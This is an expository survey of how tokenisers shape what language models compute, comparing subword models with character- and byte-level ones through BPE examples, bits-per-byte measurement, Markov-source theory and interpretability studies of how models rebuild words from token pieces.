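# Character-level and tokenised language models: what the tokeniser does for a model, and what a model must learn without it

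## Tokens, characters and bytes

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all the large ones work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list of common words, parts of rarer words, punctuation marks and single bytes. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these pieces before the network runs. A smaller group of models skips this step and processes text one character or one byte at a time.

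A network that starts from raw letters has to learn where words begin and end, which strings of letters recur, and which of those strings carry meaning. A tokeniser that supplies word-like pieces does some of this work before the text reaches the network. Which parts of reading can researchers then no longer observe in the network, and can they observe them in models that start from letters?

### Predicting the next symbol

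Every language model has a vocabulary, a fixed list of V symbols, and at each step it gives every symbol on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's parameters to give a higher probability to the symbol that actually comes next, which means lowering the sum of −log p over the training text. The method is the same for letters and tokens, but a tokenised model gives probabilities to strings of tokens rather than strings of characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* describes the problems this causes for programmers, for whom it can matter whether a prompt ends with a space.

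A network computes with numbers, so its first step turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers. It looks the vector up in an embedding table, which has one row for each symbol in the vocabulary. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives the example of a file of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters, which needs a table of 65 rows. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 rows. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the word "is" with a space before it has the number 318, and the model uses that number to fetch the matching row. Training sets the values in the row, but fetching it at run time involves no arithmetic. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) counts the lookup as zero operations when it totals the computation its models use.

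The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position in the text keeps one vector, and each layer adds to it. A position's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions by scoring the earlier positions for relevance and adding a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of research on how networks work internally, distinguishes between the part of attention that determines which positions to copy from and the part that determines what to copy. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final hidden state into V scores, one per symbol, and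 the scores into probabilities.

The choice of symbol matters so much because, before the first layer, each position holds only its own row of the embedding table and no information about its neighbours. If "newest" is one symbol, the network starts with a vector for the whole word, but if it is split into six letters, attention must combine six positions before any single hidden state can represent the word.

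### Characters, bytes and subwords

A character-level model reads and predicts one character at a time. English alone needs only a small vocabulary, but Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, lists nearly 150,000 and keeps growing. Most researchers therefore use bytes instead. The usual encoding, UTF-8, writes each character as one to four bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values, so a byte-level model can cover every script with a vocabulary of 256. A plain English letter takes one byte, so English text is the same length in bytes as in characters. Characters in other scripts take more than one byte, so text in those scripts becomes a longer sequence for a byte-level model. The Korean greeting 안녕하세요, for example, has five characters and takes fifteen bytes.

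Calling byte-level models "tokenizer-free", as people sometimes do, is an overstatement. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, argues that using bytes relocates the design of the tokeniser rather than eliminating it. That seems right, because UTF-8 is also a designed scheme, and it makes Korean text three times as long as it needs to be.

A subword is a token shorter than a word, and models that use subwords have far larger vocabularies than those that use characters or bytes. Meta's Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, with an average length of 3.7 bytes according to Pagnoni and colleagues. Llama 3 has four times as many, but the average rises only to 4.4 bytes because each added token is rarer than the last. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, ran Llama 3's tokeniser over 50,000 samples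 of English educational web text and measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token. About four bytes per token is a fair rule of thumb for English.

Long sequences take a lot of computation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token English sentence that becomes 1,000 bytes, so a plain byte-level model has to run five times as many steps. The computation for attention grows roughly with the square of the length. Pagnoni and colleagues point out, however, that in large models the feed-forward blocks account for most of the computation, because they run at every byte. Using bytes also reduces how much text a model can attend to at once. GPT-2 can attend to 1,024 positions, which hold about 4,000 characters of English as tokens or about 1,000 as bytes.

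### Byte-pair encoding on four words

The most common way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to text for translation by neural networks in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. They wanted a fixed vocabulary that could spell any word, because networks at that time could handle perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words, while languages like German form new compounds freely.

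The method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Their version also marks the end of every word. Without that mark, the first seven merges are as follows.

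| Step | Merge | Count | Tied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s → es | 9 | s + t |
| 2 | es + t → est | 9 | – |
| 3 | l + o → lo | 7 | o + w |
| 4 | lo + w → low | 7 | – |
| 5 | n + e → ne | 6 | e + w, w + est |
| 6 | ne + w → new | 6 | w + est |
| 7 | new + est → newest | 6 | – |

When two pairs have the same count, the program takes the one it counted first as it went through the words in the order given. The corpus has shrunk from 79 characters to 29 symbols, and the vocabulary has grown from 10 symbols to 17.

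The tokeniser processes a new text by splitting it into characters and applying the same merges in the same order. "newest" becomes one token. "lowest", which never occurred in the corpus, becomes low+est, because only steps 1 to 4 apply to it. "lower" becomes low+e+r.

The algorithm merges symbols by frequency, without using grammar. It has produced the superlative ending "-est" but not the comparative ending "-er", because only "-est" was frequent in this corpus. It also splits similar words differently, leaving the ending as a separate token in "lowest" but making "newest" a single token. Three more merges would turn "widest" into one token as well, and "est" would then remain in the vocabulary but no longer occur anywhere in the training text. A network trained on that text would have no chance to learn a useful vector for "est", which would first appear in its input with "lowest". Sennrich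 and colleagues report a real case of the same kind, the fragment "safeguar", which the merges had absorbed everywhere into "safeguard".

BPE as Sennrich and colleagues use it doesn't count pairs that cross a word boundary, so a hand-written rule determines the words, and the statistics determine only how each word is split. Many tokenisers, including GPT-2's, start their merges from bytes instead of characters. Researchers call this byte-level BPE, which is confusing because the models that use it are ordinary tokenised models.

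### From characters to subwords and back

Character-level networks are older than subword ones. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of the subject, goes back to Jeffrey Elman's 1990 study of recurrent networks reading strings of letters. A recurrent network takes one symbol at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. Elman found that the network's error in predicting the next letter was related to where words began.

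Most practical systems nevertheless worked on whole words. They had a closed vocabulary and replaced every word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol, so they could neither tell rare names apart nor write them. Subwords solved this, though they made sequences somewhat longer. They spread through machine translation after Sennrich and colleagues' paper and, according to Mielke and colleagues, became popular in language modelling with OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018. BERT uses WordPiece, a close relative of BPE that Google researchers had devised in 2012 for Japanese and Korean.

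Researchers also continued to work on smaller units. Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues published a deep character-level transformer in 2019, and the byte- and character-based models ByT5, CANINE and Charformer followed in 2021. None of them replaced the tokeniser as the standard approach. That same year, Mielke and colleagues doubted that any single unit would ever suit all purposes.

Byte-level models returned in December 2024, when Pagnoni and colleagues, most of them at Meta, presented the Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into chunks as it runs. They reported that it matched tokenised models in a study that went up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text. Other models with learned chunks followed, including H-Net and ByteFlow. In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on raw bytes with no built-in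 chunking, and compared them with subword models that had a vocabulary of 49,152. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper that converts an existing model of 27 billion parameters to bytes. Gigant and colleagues observe that the leading models still rely almost exclusively on subwords.

### Bits per byte

Comparing models that use different symbols takes a common scale. Loss per symbol won't do, because one token covers several bytes and is naturally harder to predict than one byte. The usual remedy is to take the total loss on a text and divide by the length of the text in bytes:

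bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here L is the sum of −ln p over all the symbols in the text, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Bits per byte also equals tokens per byte multiplied by bits per token. A subword model that averages 4 bits per token, with tokens averaging four bytes, scores 1 bit per byte, the same as a byte-level model that averages 1 bit for each byte. A model that has learned nothing and gives all 256 bytes equal probability scores exactly 8. Lower scores are better, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the measure gives some tokenisers better scores than others even when the models are untrained.

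The formula also works on a single symbol. Wang and colleagues divide the loss on each token by the token's length in bytes to see which parts of a text are hard to predict.

### Looking inside a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether those states carry some piece of information. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 recovered the number of characters so far in the line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). A good probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it or what form it takes. In this case, the count lies along a twisting curve rather than the straight line that the probe's success might suggest.

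Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal value. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the value from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, suppose the inputs are "The currency of Mexico is" and "The currency of Japan is". If copying one hidden state from the second run into the first changes the prediction from "peso" to "yen", that state carried the information the model used to choose the currency. Gurnee and colleagues similarly replaced the part of the hidden state that holds the character count with its average value at another count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses patching to find the depth at which a network assembles words from subwords, then fits a linear direction at that depth to predict whether the assembly will succeed.

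Researchers can also interpret a hidden state by finding the token whose vector it most resembles. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) does this layer by layer and finds that the match is informative in the early layers but breaks down from about the eighth. The method can only return vocabulary entries, which may be words in a tokenised model. A byte-level model has no words in its vocabulary, so the method can return only a single byte, even if the hidden state represents a word.

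### Three ways to hide computation

The statement that tokenisers hide computation can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim can mean that some work takes place outside the network. The tokeniser has counted pairs over a whole corpus and split the text at spaces, so no layer of the network has to join "n" to "e" in "newest". It can also use later text. Whether "new" is a token of its own or the beginning of "newest" depends on the letters to its right, and Gigant and colleagues point out that the token boundary therefore gives the network some information about text it has not reached. In this sense the claim is true almost by construction, and the dispute is over how much of the work the tokeniser does. It can't do all of it, since a network that receives low+est still has to combine the two pieces. Researchers call this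 detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

A second consequence is that some of the model's work is stored in the embedding table, where a researcher tracing a computation won't find it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of the steps by which a prompt leads to an output. In one example, a model completes an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", and the graph has paths from the tokens for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. These graphs start at the token embeddings. If the embedding for "Digital" already encodes that the word begins with D, the model learned this in training, and the graph doesn't show how.

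An embedding table has a good deal of room for such information. By Gigant and colleagues' figures, a table for 35,000 tokens in a model of 1.7 billion parameters holds about 70 million numbers, or about 2,000 per token. A table of the same width for 256 bytes would hold about half a million. A byte-level model can hardly store facts about words there, so it has to keep them in its layers. They may still be hard to find, but tracing does cover that part of the network.

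Finally, the statement can mean that the letters are hidden from the model. This is true of the input, because each token arrives as a number, and the number for "newest" doesn't contain the word's letters. Pagnoni and colleagues write that a tokenised model has "no direct access to the underlying byte features". But a model may learn from its training text what its input leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku also receives only token numbers, yet to place its line breaks it must have learned how many characters each token contains. Length is much less informative than spelling, though, and a model could know a token's length without knowing how it is spelled.

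## What the tokeniser settles before the network runs

*Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (Dalirrooyfard and Ye, 2026) describes three stages of tokenisation. The tokeniser first separates out special markers, such as the one that ends a document. It then splits the remaining text with a fixed pattern-matching rule, and finally applies the BPE merges inside each piece. No merge can cross a cut from an earlier stage. By the time the network runs, the tokeniser has fixed where each unit begins and ends, which strings have a stored vector, and how many steps the network takes over each stretch of text.

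The number of steps matters because an ordinary language model does the same amount of computation for every token (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Bolmo*). The seven merges learned from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" show how uneven the result can be.

| Word | Tokens | Steps with tokens | Steps with bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| newest | newest | 1 | 6 |
| lowest | low + est | 2 | 6 |
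| lower | low + e + r | 3 | 5 |
| newer | new + e + r | 3 | 5 |

"Lower" is shorter than "newest" and no harder to understand, but a tokenised model takes three times as many steps to process it because its letters were less frequent in the tokeniser's corpus. A plain byte-level model takes one step per letter, but the number of letters is no more closely related to difficulty.

### Looking ahead

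"Newer" and "newest" have the same first four letters, so a program that reads from left to right can't tell after "newe" whether "new" will be a token. Dalirrooyfard and Ye use "stable prefix" to mean the tokens that are certain whatever comes next. It is empty after "newe" and is new+e+r after "newer".

A character-level model that has read "new" must predict the next letter from the preceding characters alone. A tokenised model with the token "new" in its input can also rule out "est" as the next letters, because the tokeniser would then have produced the single token "newest". *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, in which "tokens" is one token but "tokenization" is split into "token" and "ization". A boundary after "token" therefore means that the next letter is not "s".

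Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a two-letter example. With the vocabulary AA, A and B, the string AABABAAABAAB becomes AA|B|A|B|AA|A|B|AA|B. The token A is always followed by B, because the tokeniser would have merged a second A into AA. If B follows the letter A only 30% of the time in the source, a perfectly trained tokenised model given the prompt "A" will still predict B with certainty. More training data won't help, because B does always follow the token A, even though it doesn't always follow the letter.

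This gives tokenised models no unearned advantage in loss, because they predict where a token ends when they predict the token itself. To assign a probability to "new" rather than "newest", the model has to estimate the chance that "est" doesn't follow, and its loss on that token includes the estimate. But a byte-level model that receives token boundaries from outside never has to predict them, so *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* reveals each boundary one byte late when it trains such a model for comparison. Minixhofer and colleagues let their byte-level model look ahead in the prompt, but make it predict the boundaries of its own output, which doubles its output vocabulary from 256 symbols to 512.

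*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) proves that, however long the text, a tokeniser never needs to look further ahead than the number of merges times the length of the longest token. For the toy vocabulary, this limit is 7 × 6 = 42 characters, although three letters after "new" are enough. The exact distance can be hard to find. Dalirrooyfard and Ye prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always identify every token that is already certain for arbitrary splitting rules and merge lists.

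Ordinary text is much easier than this worst case. Minixhofer and colleagues trained a small predictor to reproduce the token boundaries of an existing model, Olmo 3, using the text so far and one byte beyond. It soon got more than 99% of bytes right, compared with about 77% for a predictor that never placed a boundary, since the tokens average 4.4 bytes. After "new", the next byte is the same in "newest" and "newer", so the predictor can't tell them apart there, and cases like that must be uncommon. The extra byte does help after "flower", where it distinguishes "flowerbed" from "flowers". Without it, a predictor that ends a unit after "flower" in one word has to do so in the other. When Minixhofer and colleagues removed the extra byte, they could match either the position of the tokeniser's boundaries or the contents of its tokens, but not both, and the model did worse on its tasks.

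Users run into the look-ahead when a prompt stops in the middle of what would have been a token. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, note the common advice never to end a prompt with a space. The advice works in English, but code and Chinese still cause trouble because their tokens often don't line up with words or syntax. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) adds that people rarely notice the problem in ordinary English generation, or in chat, where special markers separate the prompt from the reply.

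The effect can also be undone without retraining. To find the probability that the next letters are "bee", Phan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "bee", then add the probability that the next token is only "b" and "ee" follows, and so on recursively. They tested this on a six-layer model trained on tokens from an artificial two-letter source, and recovered the source's true letter probabilities. A tokenised model's predictions about letters can therefore be calculated from its predictions about tokens, though the calculation doesn't show how the network produced them.

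### "Newest" is looked up, "lowest" is composed

Each time "newest" appears in the training text, training slightly adjusts the word's row in the embedding table to lower the loss. After training, the row can hold anything about the word that helped with prediction, such as that it is a superlative or related to "new". The model can then look this information up, while a model that starts from letters has to compute it again every time the word appears.

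"Lowest" has no row in the embedding table, so the layers have to combine the vectors for "low" and "est". A researcher studying how a network handles superlatives could examine that computation in "lowest", but would find only a stored result in "newest", which has its own row, although both words are formed the same way.

Sennrich and colleagues wanted to represent rare words as sequences of smaller pieces. Of 100 rare words in their German training data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, most of which a translator could render piece by piece. Their example is the German for "sewage water treatment plant", a single word made of three parts. They thought a variable number of vectors suited such a word better than one vector of fixed size. However, BPE chooses its pieces by frequency, so they needn't match the parts of the compound.

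Bolmo gives some idea of how much computation the embedding table replaces. Minixhofer and colleagues took a trained subword model and put a small network in front of it that reads bytes and produces one vector for each token-sized chunk. They trained this front end so that its vectors had the same effect on the model's first four layers as the original rows of the table. A single recurrent layer was enough, but they also kept the old table and added to each byte the row of the longest token ending there. They report that they could generally reach the same performance without the old table by making the front end larger, though this was somewhat less efficient.

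### When the vocabulary does the modelling

Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, offer a theory of why tokens help. They study Markov sources of order k, which generate one symbol at a time, with probabilities that depend only on the previous k symbols. Their main example uses the symbols 0 and 1. At order 1, each symbol differs from the one before it with probability p. At order 2, it differs with probability p from the symbol two places back, and the symbol in between has no effect.

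Take order 1 and p = 0.8. A unigram model gives each symbol a fixed probability and ignores the context. Since 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, its loss is 1 bit per symbol. A model that uses the previous symbol can reach

H = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits per symbol.

Now cut the sequence into pairs and make each pair a token. The tokens 01 and 10 each have probability 0.4, while 00 and 11 each have probability 0.1. A unigram model over these tokens still ignores the context, but its loss is now 1.722 bits per token, or 0.861 per symbol. The first symbol of each pair costs a full bit, and the second costs only 0.722, because the frequency of the pair already reflects how its second symbol depends on its first. With blocks of r symbols, the loss per symbol is

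H + (1 − H) ÷ r

| Symbols per token (r) | Vocabulary (2ʳ) | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.791 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.757 |
| No limit | – | 0.722 |

The models in this table ignore context only at the joins between tokens. The model at the bottom has fewer joins because its tokens are longer, but it is no more sophisticated than the one at the top.

The catch is the size of the vocabulary, which doubles with every extra symbol. For a source that switches only once in a thousand symbols, an independent-token model needs blocks of 87 symbols to get within twice the best possible loss, which means about 10²⁶ tokens. Most of those would never occur. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a tokeniser can do far better by learning its vocabulary from data. With d tokens, the loss of the best unigram model is at most 1 ÷ (1 − ε) times the optimum, where

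ε = log(1/δ) ÷ (0.99 log d)

and δ is the smallest probability of any symbol following any other. For the same source, about a million tokens are enough.

This bound applies to a tokeniser based on the Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression algorithm. The result for BPE is weaker. The proof covers a modified version that learns each merge from a fresh portion of the data, and it guarantees only that the loss is at most about twice the best. Rajaraman and colleagues also construct a plausible training sequence from which ordinary BPE learns a poor vocabulary, so a proof for the standard algorithm would have to show that such sequences are unlikely.

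Rajaraman and colleagues also trained transformers on the order-2 source with p = 0.8. Models trained on raw symbols did no better than the unigram loss, whatever their width, number of layers or number of attention heads. With a BPE vocabulary of only ten tokens, models with up to 70 times fewer parameters came close to the optimal loss. A model with a 20-token vocabulary predicted almost the same distribution at every position. It was still behaving like a unigram model, so nearly all the improvement had come from the vocabulary.

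They make a similar comparison on real text, with simple frequency models in place of transformers. On GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, unigram models over five standard vocabularies had losses between 1.45 and 1.70, while a character model that took the previous character into account had a loss of 2.38. The comparison is uneven because the token models store tens of thousands of frequencies, but it shows that a list of tokens and their frequencies already captures a good deal of the regularity of English, before any network has used the context.

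Splitting symbols into smaller units can raise the lowest loss a model can achieve with a fixed window, even when the window covers all the history that matters. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) proves this using a source with four symbols, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a model can use only the last three bits. If those bits are 101, they don't show whether the next bit begins a new symbol or completes one that began with 1, so the model has to make the same prediction in both cases.

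They suggest this as one reason why byte-level models have lagged behind. It seems unlikely to be a major reason for English, because UTF-8 uses different byte values to begin and continue a character, spaces mark most word boundaries, and a window of thousands of bytes leaves little doubt about the current position within a word.

### Learning the same patterns without tokens

The claim that transformers can't learn these sources from raw symbols was too strong. It never applied to order-1 sources, which Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran's own untokenised models learned. A tokenised model of the same depth and width learned them faster but ended with a slightly higher loss. For higher orders, *An Analysis of Tokenization*, the published version of the paper, changed "fail" to "incredibly slow or fail".

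Longer training makes a large difference. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer could learn sources of order 4, and one with three layers could learn order 8, the highest they tried. They explain this partly by showing that attention can double the number of symbols combined at each layer. In the first layer, each position combines its own symbol with the one before. The second layer combines that pair with the pair two places back, making four symbols, and the third makes eight. A network reading letters could combine all of "newest" in three layers this way. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) has since proved that two layers with a single head each can represent a source of any order.

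These later results use sources with randomly drawn probabilities, which the model has to infer from each sequence, rather than the switching source on which the earlier models stalled. They still make it hard to argue that transformers lack the capacity to do without tokens, and they shift attention to training. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that solutions using too few of the preceding symbols are nearly stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero and training makes little progress. This fits the long plateaus that researchers see before a model improves. On this evidence, tokens mainly reduce the training time and depth a network needs on Markov data.

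### Words that fit in one token

The tokeniser also affects which experiments are convenient. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used only names, places and objects one token long. This kept the sentences aligned, so they could average the network's internal values at each position across many examples.

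Using only single-token names is a sensible control, and it may matter little for studying how the model picks the right name. But it means that every name in the study reaches the network whole. If a name were split into three tokens, the model would have to put them together first, then produce the name one token at a time. The results can't show whether the same attention heads would handle such names. The restriction also favours words that are common in the tokeniser's corpus, which in practice means common English words.

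### Features that identify the current token

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They call these directions features and hope that each will correspond to something a person can interpret. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

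Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons for this. First, some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder lowers its error most by memorising them. Second, a token's stored vector, or something near it, remains a large part of the hidden state deep into the network. They compared the hidden states at the end of 38,000 prompts with the states that single tokens produce on their own, and found high similarity at every layer, often with the prompt's own last token among the nearest.

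Their remedy is to give the autoencoder an embedding table of its own:

reconstruction = sum of active features + constant + stored vector for the current token

With the tokens accounted for separately, the autoencoder needed about 25% fewer active features for the same accuracy and trained 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of its features now responded strongly to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features from each autoencoder, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one design, though Dooms and Wilhelm warn against reading much into such a small sample. The models tested were also small, GPT-2 small and, in a brief trial, one with 1.4 billion parameters.

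Frequent local patterns would also dominate the training of an autoencoder on a byte-level model, where one might find features for "th" and "ing". With a tokeniser, the frequent pattern is often a whole word, so a feature that responds to "newest" can look like a discovery about meaning when it largely repeats a row of the embedding table. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that autoencoders favour surface features as long as they have to reconstruct one token's state at a time, even when training also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. It proposes training autoencoders on longer stretches instead.

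### A space in the wrong place

Researchers who study reading often need the probability of a word, usually as its surprisal, −log p. When a word is split into several tokens, multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the wrong answer for GPT-2 and many other models, because their tokens include the space before a word but not the one after it.

A word's probability should include the probability that the word ends after its last token. Suppose a model gives the token " low", with its leading space, a probability of 0.02. After " low", it gives 0.7 to tokens that start a new word, 0.1 to "est" and 0.2 to "er". Suppose also that "lowest" and "lower" always end there. Multiplying only the probabilities of each word's own tokens gives 0.02 for "low", 0.002 for "lowest" and 0.004 for "lower". These add up to 0.026, more than the 0.02 given to " low", because the figure for "low" already includes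 every longer word that begins with that token. The probability of "low" as a complete word is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. The tokens that can begin a word may already have probabilities that sum to 1, and each counts as a word by itself, so adding any word of two or more tokens pushes the total above 1. They also show that the method assigns surprisal to the wrong words, because the surprisal of ending one word is counted as part of the next. They solve this by counting the space with the word before it.

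*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) works out the general case and shows that the problem depends on where the tokeniser marks the word boundary. Tokenisers that mark the end of each word, as Sennrich and colleagues' original did, avoid the problem. A character-level model also avoids it, provided the researcher includes the space that ends the word. The error comes from treating a token boundary as a word boundary, not from the network's predictions.

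### Can researchers get the missing work back?

A short program can cut text into tokens in a fraction of a second, and Minixhofer and colleagues' small predictor imitates the process almost perfectly. Sparing the network this work therefore removes little of value, at least as far as the cutting itself is concerned. Watching a network reproduce a table of merges is unlikely to teach anyone much about language.

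But the predictor in Bolmo learned from boundaries that the tokeniser had already drawn. It could also look one byte ahead, and its input included the row of the longest known token ending at each byte. BPE had already identified "newest" as a useful unit, so the predictor didn't have to. A model that starts from letters without this guidance has to find recurring strings while it is also learning to predict. The Markov experiments suggest that this is the hard part, since raw-symbol models there could stay on a plateau for a very long time before they found the pattern.

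The other answer is that nothing is lost, because the results are all in the embedding table, which anyone can study. A researcher can train probes on its rows, compare them, and test whether "newest" and "widest" share a direction that marks superlatives. This works well for questions about what the network has available when it starts, and it makes the restriction to single-token words fairly harmless in studies of what happens afterwards.

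It has two limits. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a front end trained to copy the embedding rows directly did substantially worse than one trained to match their effect four layers later, so closeness in the table is an imperfect guide to what the network will do with a vector. The more basic limit is that the finished model never combines "new" and "est" when it runs, whereas it does combine the pieces of "lowest", and researchers can look for that stage in the layers.

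## How tokenised models rebuild words from pieces

A network that receives "lowest" as low+est can't combine the two pieces until the position of "est", because attention never draws on later positions. The same goes for names. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that a model can't connect "Space" with Seattle until it has also processed "Needle", because the text might be about "Space Jam".

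Detokenisation therefore has to finish at the last piece of a word. Researchers broadly agree that attention brings information there from the earlier pieces, and that feed-forward blocks turn the mixture into something close to a single vector for the word. They disagree about how the feed-forward blocks do this.

### The word appears at its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether hidden states differ between words and non-words. They took 10,000 English words that need two to four tokens in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers, and made non-words by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its place, so an ending such as "ing" remained an ending. They then classified the hidden state at the last token by comparing it with its four nearest neighbours among states with known labels. In the first layers this did little better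 than guessing. Accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. (Researchers count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer of the network.)

A shuffled sequence is unfamiliar as well as meaningless, so the classifier might have been detecting rare pairs of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues checked this on words of three or more tokens, using the second-to-last token. Real words have familiar pairs at that point too, but the word is still incomplete, and accuracy reached only 61%.

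This shows that the model distinguishes words from non-words, but not that the hidden state identifies a particular word. To test that, Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokeniser keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them artificially into pieces such as ca+ts. At each layer, they checked whether the row of the embedding table closest to the hidden state at "ts" was the one for "cats". At layer 15, the closest row was the right one for more than 80% of words, and 93.2% of words were matched correctly in at least one layer. They also tried typos, which break words up less cleanly. For example, "develoment" becomes de+vel+oment. In the best layer, the closest row was the one for the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. Three other models showed similar trends.

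Words that the tokeniser splits have no row to compare. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat. If the model then writes out the original word, token by token, that one vector must have been enough to identify it. This worked for 64% of words with states from layers 5 to 7, and failed at every layer for 22.6% of words.

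Both figures that cover all layers are hard to interpret. For the 93.2% figure, each word had more than thirty chances to match. The 22.6% may mean that the model never forms a vector for those words, as Kaplan and colleagues tentatively suggest, or only that this prompt fails to elicit them.

They call the words a model can assemble its inner lexicon, and they used it to add new tokens to Llama2-7B. For each new token, they took the assembled vector for a multi-token word and mapped it into the format of the embedding table. They kept the model frozen and trained only a small correction to the new entries. On English Wikipedia text, the extended model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. When the new entries were averages of the vectors for the pieces, accuracy fell to 47.3%. The difference was much larger in Arabic, where accuracy was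 53.5% for the original model, 53.2% with the assembled vectors and 21.1% with averages. The layers evidently compute something from the pieces that an average doesn't contain, and the model can use the result as a word.

### The pieces fade

As the representation of the whole word forms, its pieces become harder to detect. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the hidden state at a given position, the token there or at a neighbouring position. On most tokens, the probes lost accuracy only gradually over the layers. Some words and names span several tokens. Llama2-7B, for instance, splits "northeastern" into n+ort+he+astern and "Star Wars" into two tokens. At the last token of such a word or name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the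 model replaces the pieces with the word.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear probe can fail when the information is still present in a form it can't use. In the repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues, Llama2-7B could write out every token of most multi-token words from a single state at layers 5 to 7, which suggests that the information is still there. The two results are compatible if the state no longer encodes the individual tokens but instead encodes a word from which the model can produce them.

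Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the units a model uses. Erasure is clear on average, but it proved a poor way to detect individual words. Their score for a sequence of tokens rises when the probes get worse at identifying tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and falls when they also get worse at identifying tokens outside it. They cut 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that appeared more than once. This produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. The method found less than 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama3-8B, which has a larger vocabulary, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and the list included phrases such as "gold medalists".

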